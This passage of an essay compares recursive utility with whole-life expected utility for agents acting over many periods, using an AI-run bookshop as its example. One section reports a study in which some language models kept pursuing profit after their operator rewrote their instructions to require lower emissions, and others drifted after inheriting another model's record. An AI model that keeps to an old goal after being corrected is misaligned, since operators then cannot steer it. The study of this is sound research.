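# Should an AI agent's objective depend on its own past actions? Recursive utility and whole-life expected utility compared

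## How a past action can matter to a later choice

In economics and decision theory, an agent that acts over many periods needs an objective, which is a function that ranks its possible plans. A remaining-life objective covers only the present and future periods, while a full-life objective also covers past ones. Most economic models use a remaining-life objective. The economist Chi-Lei Oscar Lau argued for a full-life objective in a working paper, *Disentangling Intertemporal Substitution and Risk Aversion under the Expected Utility Theorem* (Lau 2008), and developed part of the theory further in a journal article of the same title (Lau 2019). The choice also matters for AI agents, because somebody has to decide what such an agent should maximise over a long task, and much of the task will be in the past when the agent makes its later decisions.

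### A bookshop over four quarters

Suppose an AI agent runs a bookshop for its owner for four quarters, numbered 0 to 3. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski 2024), a textbook on the standard method for solving problems that involve a series of choices, describes the cycle that every such agent repeats. The agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward that depends on both, and enters a new state. For the bookshop, the state is the stock on the shelves and competitors' prices. The action is the prices the agent sets and the new books it orders. The reward is the quarter's profit, which the agent gives to the owner at the end of the quarter.

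Economists usually write about households, so they call what an agent receives in one period its "consumption". The bookshop agent's consumption is its quarterly profit. Its history is the record of states, actions and profits so far. A plan is a rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent might face.

Sales are uncertain, so a plan leads to a lottery, which is a list of possible profit streams with a probability attached to each. An agent that follows expected utility gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the lottery with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The shape of the utility function determines the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose utility is the square root of profit, and the agent can have either 40 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 100. The sure 40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5 (half the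 square root of 100), so the agent takes the 40 even though the gamble pays 50 on average. Economists call this risk aversion, and it arises here because the square-root curve flattens as profit grows.

### Four ways in which the past can matter

Suppose two copies of the agent reach quarter 3 with different histories and then choose differently. There are at least four possible reasons, and only one of them bears on whether an agent's objective should depend on its own past actions.

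The simplest way a past action can matter is by changing the state the agent later faces. One copy ordered too many cookbooks in quarter 1 and has no shelf space left, while the other has room for the Christmas titles. Their past orders left them with different options, and any sensible objective will reflect that.

A past action can also matter by changing the agent's beliefs. If the two copies have identical shelves, but one cut its prices last quarter and saw sales double, that copy will expect more from another price cut than the other copy does. It has learned something about customers, though its preferences about the future may be unchanged.

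The past can also change an agent's tastes. In economists' models of habit, past consumption sets the standard by which the agent judges present consumption. A copy used to profits of 100 rates a profit of 40 as a disappointment, while a copy used to 20 rates it as a success. Lau points out that such agents care about the order in which good and bad periods come, even if they do not discount the future.

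The last way a past action can matter is through the objective itself. Suppose the two copies have the same shelves, the same expectations and no habits, but one has earned nothing so far this year and the other has earned 100, which the owner already has and the agent cannot spend. Each now faces the same choice as before, 40 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 100. If the objective is the expected square root of this quarter's profit, both take the 40. If it is the expected square root of the whole year's profit, the copy that has earned nothing still takes the 40, because 6.3 is more than 5. The copy that has earned 100 takes the gamble, because the average of the square roots of 100 and 200, about 12.1, is more than the square root of 140, about 11.8.

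The agent has had one ranking of whole years from the start, and that ranking does not depend on the order of the quarters. The only change is that the agent now knows three of the four entries. An outside observer might call this a change of taste, and it would be hard to prove them wrong from a single choice. Lau describes the full-life agent as one that updates its information as history unfolds but never updates its objective, and he warns against confusing this dependence on history with habit.

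In the example, the agent's later choice depended on its past profit of 100, regardless of how it earned that profit. If one copy of the agent had earned its 100 through good service and another through a misleading advertisement, with no effect on stock, reputation or beliefs, the two would rank their remaining options identically. Past actions also enter Lau's objective only through the payoffs they brought, because that objective is a function of the consumption stream. A designer who wants a broken promise to affect an agent's later choices in its own right would have to build that into the payoff or define the objective on actions as well as payoffs.

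With language-model agents the four routes are harder to tell apart, because the history is part of the input. In the formal description in *Mimosa Framework* (2026), the model produces each step from its prompt and the full record of its earlier outputs and their results. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such a record in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock-trading job while messages in the simulation pushed them to cut emissions instead. Nearly all of the models kept to profit over 30 steps, the exception being GPT-4o-mini, an older model, which drifted towards cutting emissions. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini mid-task and gave them its record. Some that had been steady before, such as Qwen3-235B, continued its drift.

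Another test is more relevant here because the record was of the model's own actions. Each model traded for profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its standing instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

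This is not evidence that the models have full-life objectives, since nothing in their instructions gave past trades any value. A model might have treated the record as a clue to what its operator wanted, in which case the past affected its choice through its beliefs, or it might have just continued a pattern. The first explanation has some support for GPT-5-mini, because a more explicit prompt removed most of its drift after a takeover, but the same change made little difference to most of the other models. Behaviour that depends on the past is easy to find, but that doesn't settle whether the objective should depend on it. The rest of the argument concerns objectives that somebody has written down.

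### Why the standard objective can ignore the past

The usual objective in economics is the expected discounted sum of period utilities. For the bookshop it is

E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + β³u(c₃)]

where c₀ to c₃ are the four quarterly profits, u is the utility of one quarter's profit, E is the expectation over everything still uncertain, and β is the discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later profits count for less. When the agent reaches quarter 2, it knows its first two profits, and the objective becomes

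u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + E[β²u(c₂) + β³u(c₃)].

The first two terms are now the same for every plan the agent could still follow, so it can drop them without changing which plan scores highest. In the earlier example, if we take the square root of each quarter's profit separately and ignore discounting, the copy that earned 100 in an earlier quarter now compares 10 + 6.3 with 10 + 5. It takes the sure 40, just as its twin does.

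The full-life and remaining-life versions of this objective therefore always agree. Lau accepts this, but he thinks the past terms strictly belong in the formula, and that economists can leave them out only because the objective is a sum in which the periods never interact.

The form has had doubters from early on. Sargent and Stachurski recall that Paul Samuelson, who did much to popularise it, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people's preferences take this form.

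### One curve for two attitudes

What the discounted sum gives up for its convenience is easiest to see with power utility, the most common choice of u:

u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with ρ positive and different from 1.

The number ρ is the agent's coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply its utility curve bends. The higher ρ is, the more the agent will give up to avoid a gamble of a given proportional size. ρ also affects choices that involve no risk. Suppose the agent can move consumption from quarter 0 to quarter 1 at a return R, so that one unit given up now brings R units later. It does best when the last unit consumed in quarter 0 is worth as much to it as the R units that unit would have brought in quarter 1, which gives c₁/c₀ = (βR)^(1/ρ). A 1% rise in the return therefore raises the ratio of later to earlier consumption by about 1/ρ per cent. This responsiveness,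 called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, is the reciprocal of the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

With ρ at 4, an even gamble between 50 and 100 is worth the same to the agent as about 60.6 for certain. Without risk or discounting, receiving 50 in one quarter and 100 in the next is worth the same as receiving about 60.6 in both, because the calculation is the same. With ρ at 0.5, both figures rise to about 72.9. No value of ρ describes an agent that is wary of gambles but tolerates uneven profits, though an owner who can borrow in weak quarters might want one.

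There is also little reason to expect the two attitudes to go together in people. Lau cites a 1997 survey by Robert Barsky and three colleagues that found no significant relationship between the two. He also links the assumed tie between them to the equity premium puzzle, which is that the standard model cannot explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds unless it assumes that investors are implausibly afraid of risk.

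Economists disagree about why an agent's attitude to risk is tied to its attitude to spread over time. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) attribute the tie to expected utility itself, while Lau attributes it to summing a separate utility for each period. Lau observes that this sum is an extra assumption, because the expected utility theorem guarantees only that a reasonable agent's choices fit *some* utility function over whole consumption streams. The bookshop agent that maximises the expected square root of the year's total profit shows that Lau is right. It follows expected utility and is averse to risk, but it does not mind how profit is spread over the year. With a discounted sum, an agent that did not mind the spread would need a straight-line u, and it would then be indifferent to risk as well.

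Lau has another way of bringing out the cost, and it needs no particular formula for u. Consider two quarters without discounting, in each of which profit is either high (H) or low (L). One lottery gives an even chance of (H, H) and (L, L). The other gives an even chance of (H, L) and (L, H). Under the additive objective their values are

½[u(H) + u(H)] + ½[u(L) + u(L)] = u(H) + u(L)

½[u(H) + u(L)] + ½[u(L) + u(H)] = u(H) + u(L).

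The agent is indifferent whatever the shape of u, because the additive objective depends only on the odds in each quarter taken alone, and those are even in both lotteries. Discounting would multiply both values by the same factor and leave them equal. Yet the first lottery brings either two good quarters or two bad ones, while the second guarantees one of each. Lau interprets the indifference as two effects that always cancel, since the second lottery has more variation within each possible life but less risk about which life the agent will get.

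Sargent and Stachurski compare two jobs. In the first, the employer tosses a coin on your first morning and, depending on how it lands, pays you either $10,000 a day or $1 a day for the rest of your life. In the second, the employer tosses the coin every morning to decide which of the two amounts you get that day. Anyone who prefers one job to the other has preferences that no discounted sum can represent.

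Experiments suggest that many people care whether good outcomes at different times come together. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) had a representative sample of Danish adults choose between two lotteries, with payments between two weeks and twelve months apart. One lottery paid well on both dates or badly on both, and the other mixed a good payment with a bad one. The subjects leaned towards the mixed lottery, and the researchers rejected the additive form of utility. In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) had people value each lottery separately, in case direct comparison exaggerated the effect. The average subject still preferred the mixed lottery. But depending on the measure, between 29% and 46% of subjects were indifferent, and another 21% to 31% preferred good outcomes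 to come together and bad outcomes to come together.

That is decent evidence against the discounted sum as a description of the average person. It gives little support to Lau's alternative as a description, since Rohde and Yu also found that most of their subjects violated expected utility over whole streams, even in its non-additive form. A designer is free to give an AI agent preferences that few people have. In the bookshop case, those preferences should depend on the owner's situation. If the business could survive one bad quarter but not two in a row, the owner has good reason to want an agent that prefers the mixed lottery.

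The agent that maximises the expected square root of the year's total does prefer the mixed lottery. With H at 100 and L at 0, the mixed lottery scores 10 and the other about 7.1. Last quarter's profit also affected this agent's choice in quarter 3, and both results have the same cause. The value of one quarter's profit depends on the profit in the other quarters, so past profit does not cancel out when the agent compares its options.

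The two main proposals for separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time differ in whether they include the past. Recursive utility ranks plans by combining present consumption with the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as its uncertain future, and leaves out everything before the present. *Recursive Preferences* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2005) surveys this approach, whose best-known form is Epstein–Zin utility. Lau's constancy-equivalence expected utility converts each possible whole life, including the past, into the constant level of consumption that would be exactly as good, and ranks plans by the expected utility of that level.

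## Recursive aggregators: valuing only what is still to come

An agent with a recursive objective works out what a plan is worth by starting at the end and moving backwards. Suppose for now that nothing is uncertain, and that one of the bookshop agent's plans will bring profits of 64, 16, 100 and 36 in quarters 0 to 3. In quarter 3 the plan is worth that quarter's profit, 36. To get the value in quarter 2, the agent combines the profit of 100 with the 36 still to come. It does this with a function W, the time aggregator. One with easy arithmetic is

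W(c, V) = (½√c + ½√V)²

where c is the present quarter's profit and V is the value of everything after it. The plan is then worth (5 + 3)² = 64 in quarter 2, (2 + 4)² = 36 in quarter 1 and (4 + 3)² = 49 in quarter 0.

Once the agent reaches quarter 1, the 64 it earned in quarter 0 no longer affects the plan's value. The plan would be worth 36 in quarter 1 even if the agent had earned nothing in quarter 0, though it would then have been worth 9 at the start of the year instead of 49. The agent also never disagrees with its earlier self about what to do next. W rises with V, so the plan with the highest value from quarter 1 onwards is also the best one to follow from quarter 1 when judged in quarter 0, whatever the agent earns in quarter 0.

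The general rule is

Vₜ = W(cₜ, Vₜ₊₁).

Tjalling Koopmans derived the recursive form in 1960 from conditions on how an agent ranks endless, risk-free streams of consumption. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, credit him with the first foundations for a recursive objective. The discounted sum is the special case W(c, V) = u(c) + βV. Koopmans's form also covers many other objectives, such as W(c, V) = u(c) + β(c)V, an example from Backus and colleagues in which the agent's patience depends on its current consumption. This formula could describe a shop that discounts the next quarter heavily when it can barely pay this quarter's rent, which a discounted sum could not.

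### Adding risk

When the future is uncertain, Vₜ₊₁ has several possible values and the agent needs one number to put into W. It uses the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount it finds exactly as good as the lottery over those values. Writing μ for the certainty equivalent, the rule becomes

Vₜ = W(cₜ, μₜ(Vₜ₊₁)).

The subscript on μ means the agent uses the probabilities it holds in period t. In *Behavior under risk*, a survey of theories of choice, Epstein requires only that a sure amount be its own certainty equivalent and that μ rise when the odds shift towards better outcomes.

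Suppose that quarter 3 of the bookshop plan will bring either 4 or 64 with equal chance, instead of 36 for certain. If the agent's attitude to risk is logarithmic, it averages the logarithms of the two amounts and converts the result back into an amount. For two equally likely amounts, this gives the square root of their product, here √(4 × 64) = 16. The plan is now worth (5 + 2)² = 49 in quarter 2, down from 64.

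In this formula, W alone determines how the agent ranks streams without risk, because μ leaves sure amounts unchanged. A designer can therefore make the agent more cautious by replacing μ with a certainty equivalent that is lower for every gamble, without changing the agent's willingness to move profit between quarters. With the discounted sum, a designer cannot adjust the agent's attitude to risk separately from its attitude to timing.

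Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, laid the foundations for a version in which μ comes from expected utility. The agent averages an increasing function φ of the possible values and then applies the inverse of φ, so that μ(V) = φ⁻¹(E[φ(V)]). In their theory, the agent ranks probability trees, which record both the probability of each profit stream and when each piece of uncertainty resolves. Two trees that give the same streams the same probabilities can therefore have different values if their uncertainty resolves at different times.

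Kreps and Porteus worked with a finite number of periods. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin extended the approach to an infinite horizon and to certainty equivalents that do not come from expected utility. In one of these, called disappointment aversion, the agent gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the certainty equivalent.

### The axioms, and the one that removes the past

Economists justify a formula like this with axioms, which are conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the formula to describe them. Here, p and q are plans for the periods still to come, h is the agent's history, and p ≽ₜ,ₕ q means that in period t, after history h, the agent finds p at least as good as q.

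The most basic requirement is that the ranking be a weak order. The agent can compare any two plans, and its comparisons never go round in a circle:

p ≽ q or q ≽ p; and if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.

This excludes an agent that prefers a sale to an advertisement, an advertisement to new stock, and new stock to a sale. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, do not require every pair of plans to be comparable, because over an infinite horizon consumption can grow without limit and leave two streams with no sensible ranking. This problem does not arise over four quarters.

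Continuity says that tiny changes in a plan cannot produce a sudden reversal:

if the plans p₁, p₂, p₃, … approach p, and each of them satisfies pₙ ≽ q, then p ≽ q.

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Suppose an agent always picks the plan with the lower chance of bankruptcy and looks at profit only to break ties. It will prefer a low-profit plan to a lucrative one if the low-profit plan is safer by any margin, but switch to the lucrative plan when the margin reaches zero. If an agent's ranking is a weak order and satisfies continuity, it can be represented by a continuous numerical value function.

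Three more axioms relate one period to the next. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) calls preferences "recursive" only if they satisfy all of them.

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep to its earlier ranking when the time comes. Let (c, p) stand for consumption of c now followed by plan p, and let pₛ be what remains of p if situation s arises in the next period. Then

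if pₛ ≽ₜ₊₁,₍ₕ,c₎ qₛ in every situation s, then (c, p) ≽ₜ,ₕ (c, q),

and the preference is strict now if it will be strict in some situation that has a positive probability. An agent violates this if it plans in quarter 1 to clear its old stock in quarter 2, learns nothing new, and then decides to keep the stock after all.

Stationarity requires the agent to rank plans the same way whenever they begin. If p and q describe what happens from the starting date onwards, then, after the same history,

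p ≽ₜ q if and only if p ≽ₜ₊₁ q.

Stationarity rules out preferences that depend on the calendar or the agent's age. It applies to models with an infinite horizon, since a plan that takes four quarters cannot start in quarter 2 of a four-quarter life. The finite-horizon theory of Kreps and Porteus does not assume stationarity and lets the aggregator W differ from period to period.

History independence, finally, says that

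p ≽ₜ,ₕ q if and only if p ≽ₜ,ₕ′ q, for any two histories h and h′.

The histories may still affect which plans are available and how likely each outcome is, but they must not affect how the agent ranks the plans themselves. This excludes the bookshop agent that maximised the expected square root of the year's total profit, because its choice in quarter 3 depended on what it had already earned.

History independence is the axiom that removes the past. It would be natural to suspect dynamic consistency instead, because an agent whose ranking depends on what has happened may look like one that keeps changing its mind. Epstein shows why that is a mistake. Let V be the agent's objective at the start of its life, and let the objective in period T be V with the consumption it has already received filled in:

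V_T(c_T, c_T₊₁, …) = V(c₀, …, c_T₋₁, c_T, c_T₊₁, …).

The agent now ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked them in advance, given that history. The square-root agent follows the plan it would have made in quarter 0, which is to gamble on 0 or 100 if it has 100 in hand by quarter 3 and to take the sure 40 if it has nothing.

History independence is easy to miss because economists often build it into an axiom with another name. Chew and Epstein's recursivity axiom reads like plain dynamic consistency. If the agent will prefer one plan's continuation in every situation next period, it should prefer that plan today. But they use the agent's original ranking for next period's choice, which removes past consumption from the comparison. They say this treats the agent "as though time begins anew". Klibanoff and Ozdenoren's single "sure-thing" axiom has the same effect. They note that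 it makes the agent's preferences independent of both past prizes and events that might have happened but did not.

Ignoring missed alternatives is different from ignoring past consumption. Suppose the bookshop had an even chance of a profit of 100 last quarter and made 20. An agent that minds missing the 100 is responding to something that never happened. Epstein first rules out such responses, then adds a further restriction that rules out dependence on past consumption. Whole-life expected utility satisfies only the first restriction. He does not call dependence on missed alternatives irrational, since an agent might feel disappointment or relief. He excludes past consumption because this makes the theory more specific and easier to work with, as the agent can then solve its problem without keeping a record of what it has consumed. That is a good reason for a modeller to adopt the axiom,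 but it doesn't show that an agent that violates the axiom has made a mistake.

The recursion is convenient because, as Backus and colleagues point out, it turns a problem with many periods into a series of two-period problems, each involving the present and a single index of the future. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) extended their criterion from lotteries to strategies, so that it could rank an agent's options at each stage of a finite problem.

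### A recursive objective can include the past

The original theory is more permissive than the versions in common use. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren note that the general representation of Kreps and Porteus lets utilities and aggregators depend on the outcomes the agent has already received. In that form the rule is

Vₜ = Wₜ(hₜ, cₜ, μₜ(Vₜ₊₁)),

with the history hₜ as an extra input. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren leave it out of their own model, mainly because it makes the notation heavier without adding much insight. They say that anyone who wanted to describe habits could put it back, and adjust the axioms to match.

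"Recursive" means only that the agent computes today's value from today's consumption and tomorrow's value; the past may or may not be an input too. The square-root agent fits this general rule. Let S be its profit so far this year. In quarter 3 the value is the expected square root of S + c₃, and in each earlier quarter it is the expected value of the next quarter's value, with S updated each quarter. This agent works backwards like any other, but it has to keep a record of S. When economists contrast recursive utility with a full-life objective, they mean the version that also assumes history independence, and the rest of this section concerns that version.

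### The Epstein–Zin formula

The best-known member of the family uses a power function for time and another for risk:

Vₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^k + βμₜ(Vₜ₊₁)^k]^(1/k), with k = 1 − 1/ψ

μₜ(Vₜ₊₁) = (Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

Here ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Logarithms replace the powers when either equals 1. The first bookshop example used this aggregator with ψ = 2 and β = ½.

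In the discounted sum, one number set both the agent's attitude to risk and its attitude to variation over time. Here, γ sets the first and ψ the second. With γ = 4, ψ = 2 and equal weight on two quarters, an even gamble between 50 and 100 is worth 60.6, while 50 in one quarter and 100 in the next is worth 72.9. If γ equals 1/ψ, one number again determines both attitudes, and the agent ranks plans exactly as a discounted sum would.

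The formula is also scaled so that Vₜ equals c if consumption is a constant amount c in every remaining period. When there is no risk, Vₜ is therefore the constant level of consumption that would be as good as the rest of the agent's life. Lau's constancy equivalent is the same kind of number, but it covers the whole life.

To see that the past is absent, it is enough to write out the values in periods 0 and 1:

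V₀ = [(1 − β)c₀^k + βμ₀(V₁)^k]^(1/k)

V₁ = [(1 − β)c₁^k + βμ₁(V₂)^k]^(1/k).

Period-0 consumption appears in the first line but not in the second. In quarter 3, one copy of the bookshop agent has 100 from earlier quarters and the other has nothing. If γ is ½, which gives the same square-root attitude to risk as before, both copies value the gamble on 0 or 100 at (½ × 10)² = 25 and take the sure 40.

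Backus and colleagues work through a larger case, in which an investor decides each period how much wealth to consume and how to invest the rest. The highest utility the investor can reach is current wealth multiplied by a number that depends only on market conditions. Two investors with the same wealth in the same market therefore make the same choices, even if one has lived frugally for decades and the other has just spent most of a fortune.

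### Paying for news that the agent cannot use

Leaving out the past has a side effect even when the agent has little past to leave out. Suppose an agent will receive 4 now and then either 1 or 9 with equal chance. It cannot save, borrow or change anything. Its aggregator is addition, W(c, V) = c + V, and its attitude to risk is logarithmic, so the certainty equivalent of two equally likely amounts is again the square root of their product.

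If the agent learns the outcome before the first payment, it faces a gamble between a life worth 4 + 1 = 5 and a life worth 4 + 9 = 13, which it values at √(5 × 13), or about 8.06. If it learns the outcome only when the second payment arrives, it adds the first payment, 4, to the certainty equivalent of the second, √(1 × 9) = 3, for a value of 7.

The payments and their odds are identical in the two cases, but the agent would give up about 0.94 from its first payment to get the news early. This amount is the x that solves √((5 − x)(13 − x)) = 7. Economists call this a preference for early resolution of uncertainty, and they call the amount the agent would pay a timing premium.

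This preference is separate from the ordinary value of information. Early word of next quarter's sales would help the bookshop order the right stock, and an agent with any sensible objective would pay for that. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) make the same distinction. Early news about income can help with planning, whereas the preference in the Kreps–Porteus model is about consumption that is already fixed, and they call it purely "psychic".

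The agent values early news at 8.06 and late news at 7 because it counts the sure 4 as part of the gamble only when the news is early. With early news, it applies its attitude to risk to totals of 5 and 13, where the better outcome is 2.6 times the worse one. With late news, it applies the same attitude to 1 and 9, where the better outcome is nine times the worse one, because the recursion values the future on its own and adds the present afterwards. An agent with a logarithmic attitude to risk minds a gamble less when it also has a larger sure amount. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, ties the preference for early resolution to this feature, which economists call decreasing absolute risk aversion. In the Epstein–Zin formula, the agent wants early news when γ is greater than 1/ψ and late news when γ is smaller. An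 agent that applied the logarithm to its lifetime total would get 8.06 either way.

The timing premium also affects choices that don't seem to be about timing, such as the choice between the job with a single coin toss for life and the job with a new toss every morning. In a two-day version, each day pays 1 or 9, and the agent values the jobs just before the first toss. With one toss for both days, the total is 2 or 18, and the job is worth √(2 × 18) = 6. With a new toss each day, the agent values the second day at √(1 × 9) = 3, so after the first toss it has either 4 or 12, and the job is worth √(4 × 12), about 6.93. The agent prefers the daily toss because a good day can follow a bad one.

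If the employer instead makes both daily tosses on the first morning and announces the results, the totals are 2, 10, 10 and 18 with equal chance, which is worth about 7.75 to the agent. Spreading the risk over two tosses therefore adds 1.75 to the job's value, and waiting for the second result takes away 0.82 of that. Stanca describes the choice between such jobs as a trade-off between hedging and information, and works out when hedging outweighs information. For agents that prefer early resolution at every discount factor, it does so if the relative risk aversion of φ never falls as the agent becomes better off. Epstein–Zin utility meets that condition.

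### How large the premium can be, and whether it is defensible

The amounts can be substantial. Take an Epstein–Zin agent with ψ = 1, and suppose its consumption grows each year by a random percentage that is independent of earlier years and roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The agent can learn its whole future path of consumption next year, or learn it one year at a time. Solving the recursion in both cases shows that, to get the news next year, it would give up a share of its present and future consumption equal to

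1 − exp[−β²(γ − 1)σ² / (2(1 − β²))].

With γ = 10, β = 0.98 and σ = 2%, the share is about 4.3%, meaning that the agent would accept a permanent cut of that size in exchange for knowledge that doesn't change what it does. The share rises to about 15% if half of any surprise in growth carries over into the following year, because the agent then learns more about the distant future from each surprise. With γ = 1, which makes the objective a discounted sum of logarithms, the share is zero.

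Building on a 2014 paper by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, Stanca used a standard model of share prices to calculate how much wealth the agent would give up to remove all persistence from its consumption growth. This amount differs from a timing premium because removing persistence changes the consumption itself as well as when the agent learns about it. With the parameters economists usually choose, Stanca found the amount unreasonably high in light of experimental evidence. Both calculations are reasons to check what else a pair of values for γ and ψ implies before adopting it.

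Another objection, this one of principle, is that recursive preferences can favour a plan that leaves the agent worse off in every state. Suppose the agent with payments of 4 and then 1 or 9 pays 0.5 for early news. It now receives 3.5 and then 1 or 9, so it has 0.5 less whichever way the coin falls. Yet its objective rises from 7 to √(4.5 × 12.5) = 7.5. Marinacci and colleagues show that recursive preferences which never favour a plan with lower discounted utility in every state need a certainty equivalent that rises by exactly 4 when every outcome rises by 4. The square root of the product rises by about 5.06.

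Chew and Epstein faced the same conflict. They showed that, given their other axioms, their recursivity axiom and the requirement that an agent never choose a plan that is worse in this way together imply expected utility over whole streams. They kept the requirement and weakened recursivity, while Epstein and Zin kept recursivity.

People can defend paying for early news on the grounds that waiting is unpleasant. Someone expecting a medical test result may reasonably pay to have it sooner even if no treatment depends on it. But the Epstein–Zin formula does not measure how unpleasant the waiting is. Once γ and ψ are set to describe the agent's attitudes to risk and to time, they also fix the timing premium, whether or not the agent minds waiting. Stanca makes a similar complaint and proposes a more flexible φ that partly separates caution from the demand for early news.

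A second defence is that Epstein–Zin utility, combined with persistent growth in consumption, can account for the high returns on shares that the discounted sum cannot explain. This is evidence for the formula as a whole, but not for the timing preference in particular. According to Stanca, the model matches those returns because its investors dislike persistent risks, and despite their preference for early news, which makes shares more attractive to them.

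The best defence, I think most theorists would say, is that the alternatives cost more.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that no existing model combines dynamic consistency, indifference to when news arrives, and separate attitudes to risk and time. The discounted sum does not separate the two attitudes, and under the Kreps–Porteus model an agent can care when news arrives.

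An older proposal by Larry Selden and Ingrid Stux has both of these but lacks the consistency. Their agent replaces each period's uncertain consumption with its certainty equivalent and then adds up the periods, so it values a payment of 4 followed by 1 or 9 at 7, regardless of when the news arrives. But as news comes in, it recalculates the certainty equivalents with the new odds and may then abandon its plan. Kubler and colleagues find conditions on a consumption and investment problem under which this agent keeps to its plan. It then makes the same choices as a Kreps–Porteus agent, so the dispute about timing doesn't affect what the agent does in those problems.

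The claim that no model has all three properties holds only for objectives that leave out the past. Epstein himself discusses one that has them all:

E[f(u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …)], with f increasing and concave.

Making f more concave makes the agent more cautious without changing how it ranks streams that carry no risk. The timing of news does not matter to the agent, because it takes a single expectation over whole lives. The agent also keeps to its plans, as long as it leaves its past consumption inside the brackets. Epstein rejects this objective because it makes the agent's attitude to risk depend on its past in a way he finds implausible. Lau, whose objective also gives no weight to the timing of news, accepts that dependence.

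## Constancy-equivalence expected utility: valuing the whole life at once

Lau's method uses two functions. One converts each possible life into its constancy equivalent and the other sets the agent's attitude to risk, so a designer can change one without changing the other.

An agent lives for two periods, does not discount, and judges a sure life by adding the square roots of its consumption in the two periods. The life (9, 1), with consumption of 9 and then 1, scores 3 + 1 = 4. A constant 4 also scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the constancy equivalent of (9, 1) is 4. The life (16, 16) is already constant, so its constancy equivalent is 16. If the agent has an even chance of each life and a logarithmic attitude to risk, it values the lottery at √(4 × 16) = 8, the same as receiving 8 in both periods for certain.

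The same calculation separates the effect of unevenness from the effect of risk. The lottery gives an average total of 21 over the two periods. Replacing each possible life with its constancy equivalent would lower that average to 20 and leave the agent no worse off. To remove the uncertainty as well, the agent would accept a sure total of 16. It would therefore give up 1 to remove unevenness and another 4 to remove risk. Lau calls these amounts the variation premium and the risk premium, though he states them period by period.

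### The definition and the axioms

Let U be the function by which the agent ranks lives when nothing is uncertain, and let c₀ to c_T be its consumption from the first period to the last. The constancy equivalent of a life is the number c̄ that satisfies

U(c₀, c₁, …, c_T) = U(c̄, c̄, …, c̄).

U need not be a sum. A bookshop agent could judge a year by its worst quarter, so the constancy equivalent would be the lowest quarterly profit. It could also have habits, so that the order of the quarters matters. Lau requires only that every life have a constancy equivalent, which excludes absolute priorities. For example, an agent that compares lives by period 0 and uses period 1 only to break ties ranks a constant 9 above (9, 1) and every lower constant below (9, 1), so no constant is exactly as good as (9, 1).

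For uncertain lives he starts from the four standard axioms of expected utility. Here p, q and r are lotteries over whole lives, and the agent ranks them at the start of its life. Completeness and transitivity make the ranking a weak order, as in the recursive theory. Continuity, in the form that suits lotteries, says that

if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q,

where ≻ means "strictly better than". Independence says that

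p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r,

for every r and every probability α above 0. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives the agent p with probability α and r otherwise. Whatever the agent would get in the other case must not affect its choice between p and q. An agent with disappointment aversion can violate this, because a better r raises its certainty equivalent and turns some outcomes of p into disappointments.

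Lau adds one assumption of his own, constancy indifference. It requires the agent to be indifferent between a lottery over lives and the lottery made by replacing each life with its constancy equivalent. In the example, the agent must find an even chance of (9, 1) or (16, 16) as good as an even chance of (4, 4) or (16, 16).

His lemma is that an agent that meets all these conditions ranks lotteries by

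E[v(c̄)]

for some function v. The proof is short. Constancy indifference turns a lottery over lives into a lottery over constant lives, each of which amounts to a single number. The ordinary expected utility theorem for amounts then supplies v.

Lau presents this as a special case of the general theorem, in which the agent ranks lotteries by E[w(c)] for some function w of the whole life, but it excludes very little. The agent finds (9, 1) and (4, 4) equally good, so independence already lets us swap one for the other inside a lottery. Any expected-utility agent whose lives all have constancy equivalents therefore fits the formula, with v(x) equal to the value of w at a constant x. Constancy indifference adds anything only when the four standard axioms are assumed just for lotteries over constant lives, and Lau notes that his result needs no more than that. He therefore mainly offers a way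 to choose w, which the general theorem does not provide.

### Why constancy indifference is about news

Lau interprets constancy indifference as indifference to the timing of news. If somebody drew the lottery now and told the agent its entire future, the agent would by definition be indifferent between that future and its constancy equivalent. In reality, the agent learns the last part of its future only at the end of its life. Assuming that it is still indifferent to replacing the future with its constancy equivalent therefore means assuming that it doesn't care when it finds out.

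The assumption excludes the recursive agent that paid for early news. When the news came late, that agent assigned a value of 7 to a payment of 4 followed by either 1 or 9. It simply adds its payments when nothing is uncertain, so the constancy equivalents of (4, 1) and (4, 9) are 2.5 and 6.5. If each life is replaced with its constant equivalent, the first payment reveals the second, so the news comes early and the agent values the new lottery at 8.06.

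Unlike the probability trees of Kreps and Porteus, a lottery over lives does not specify what the agent learns and when, so Lau has excluded the timing of information before he states any axiom.

### The form with power functions

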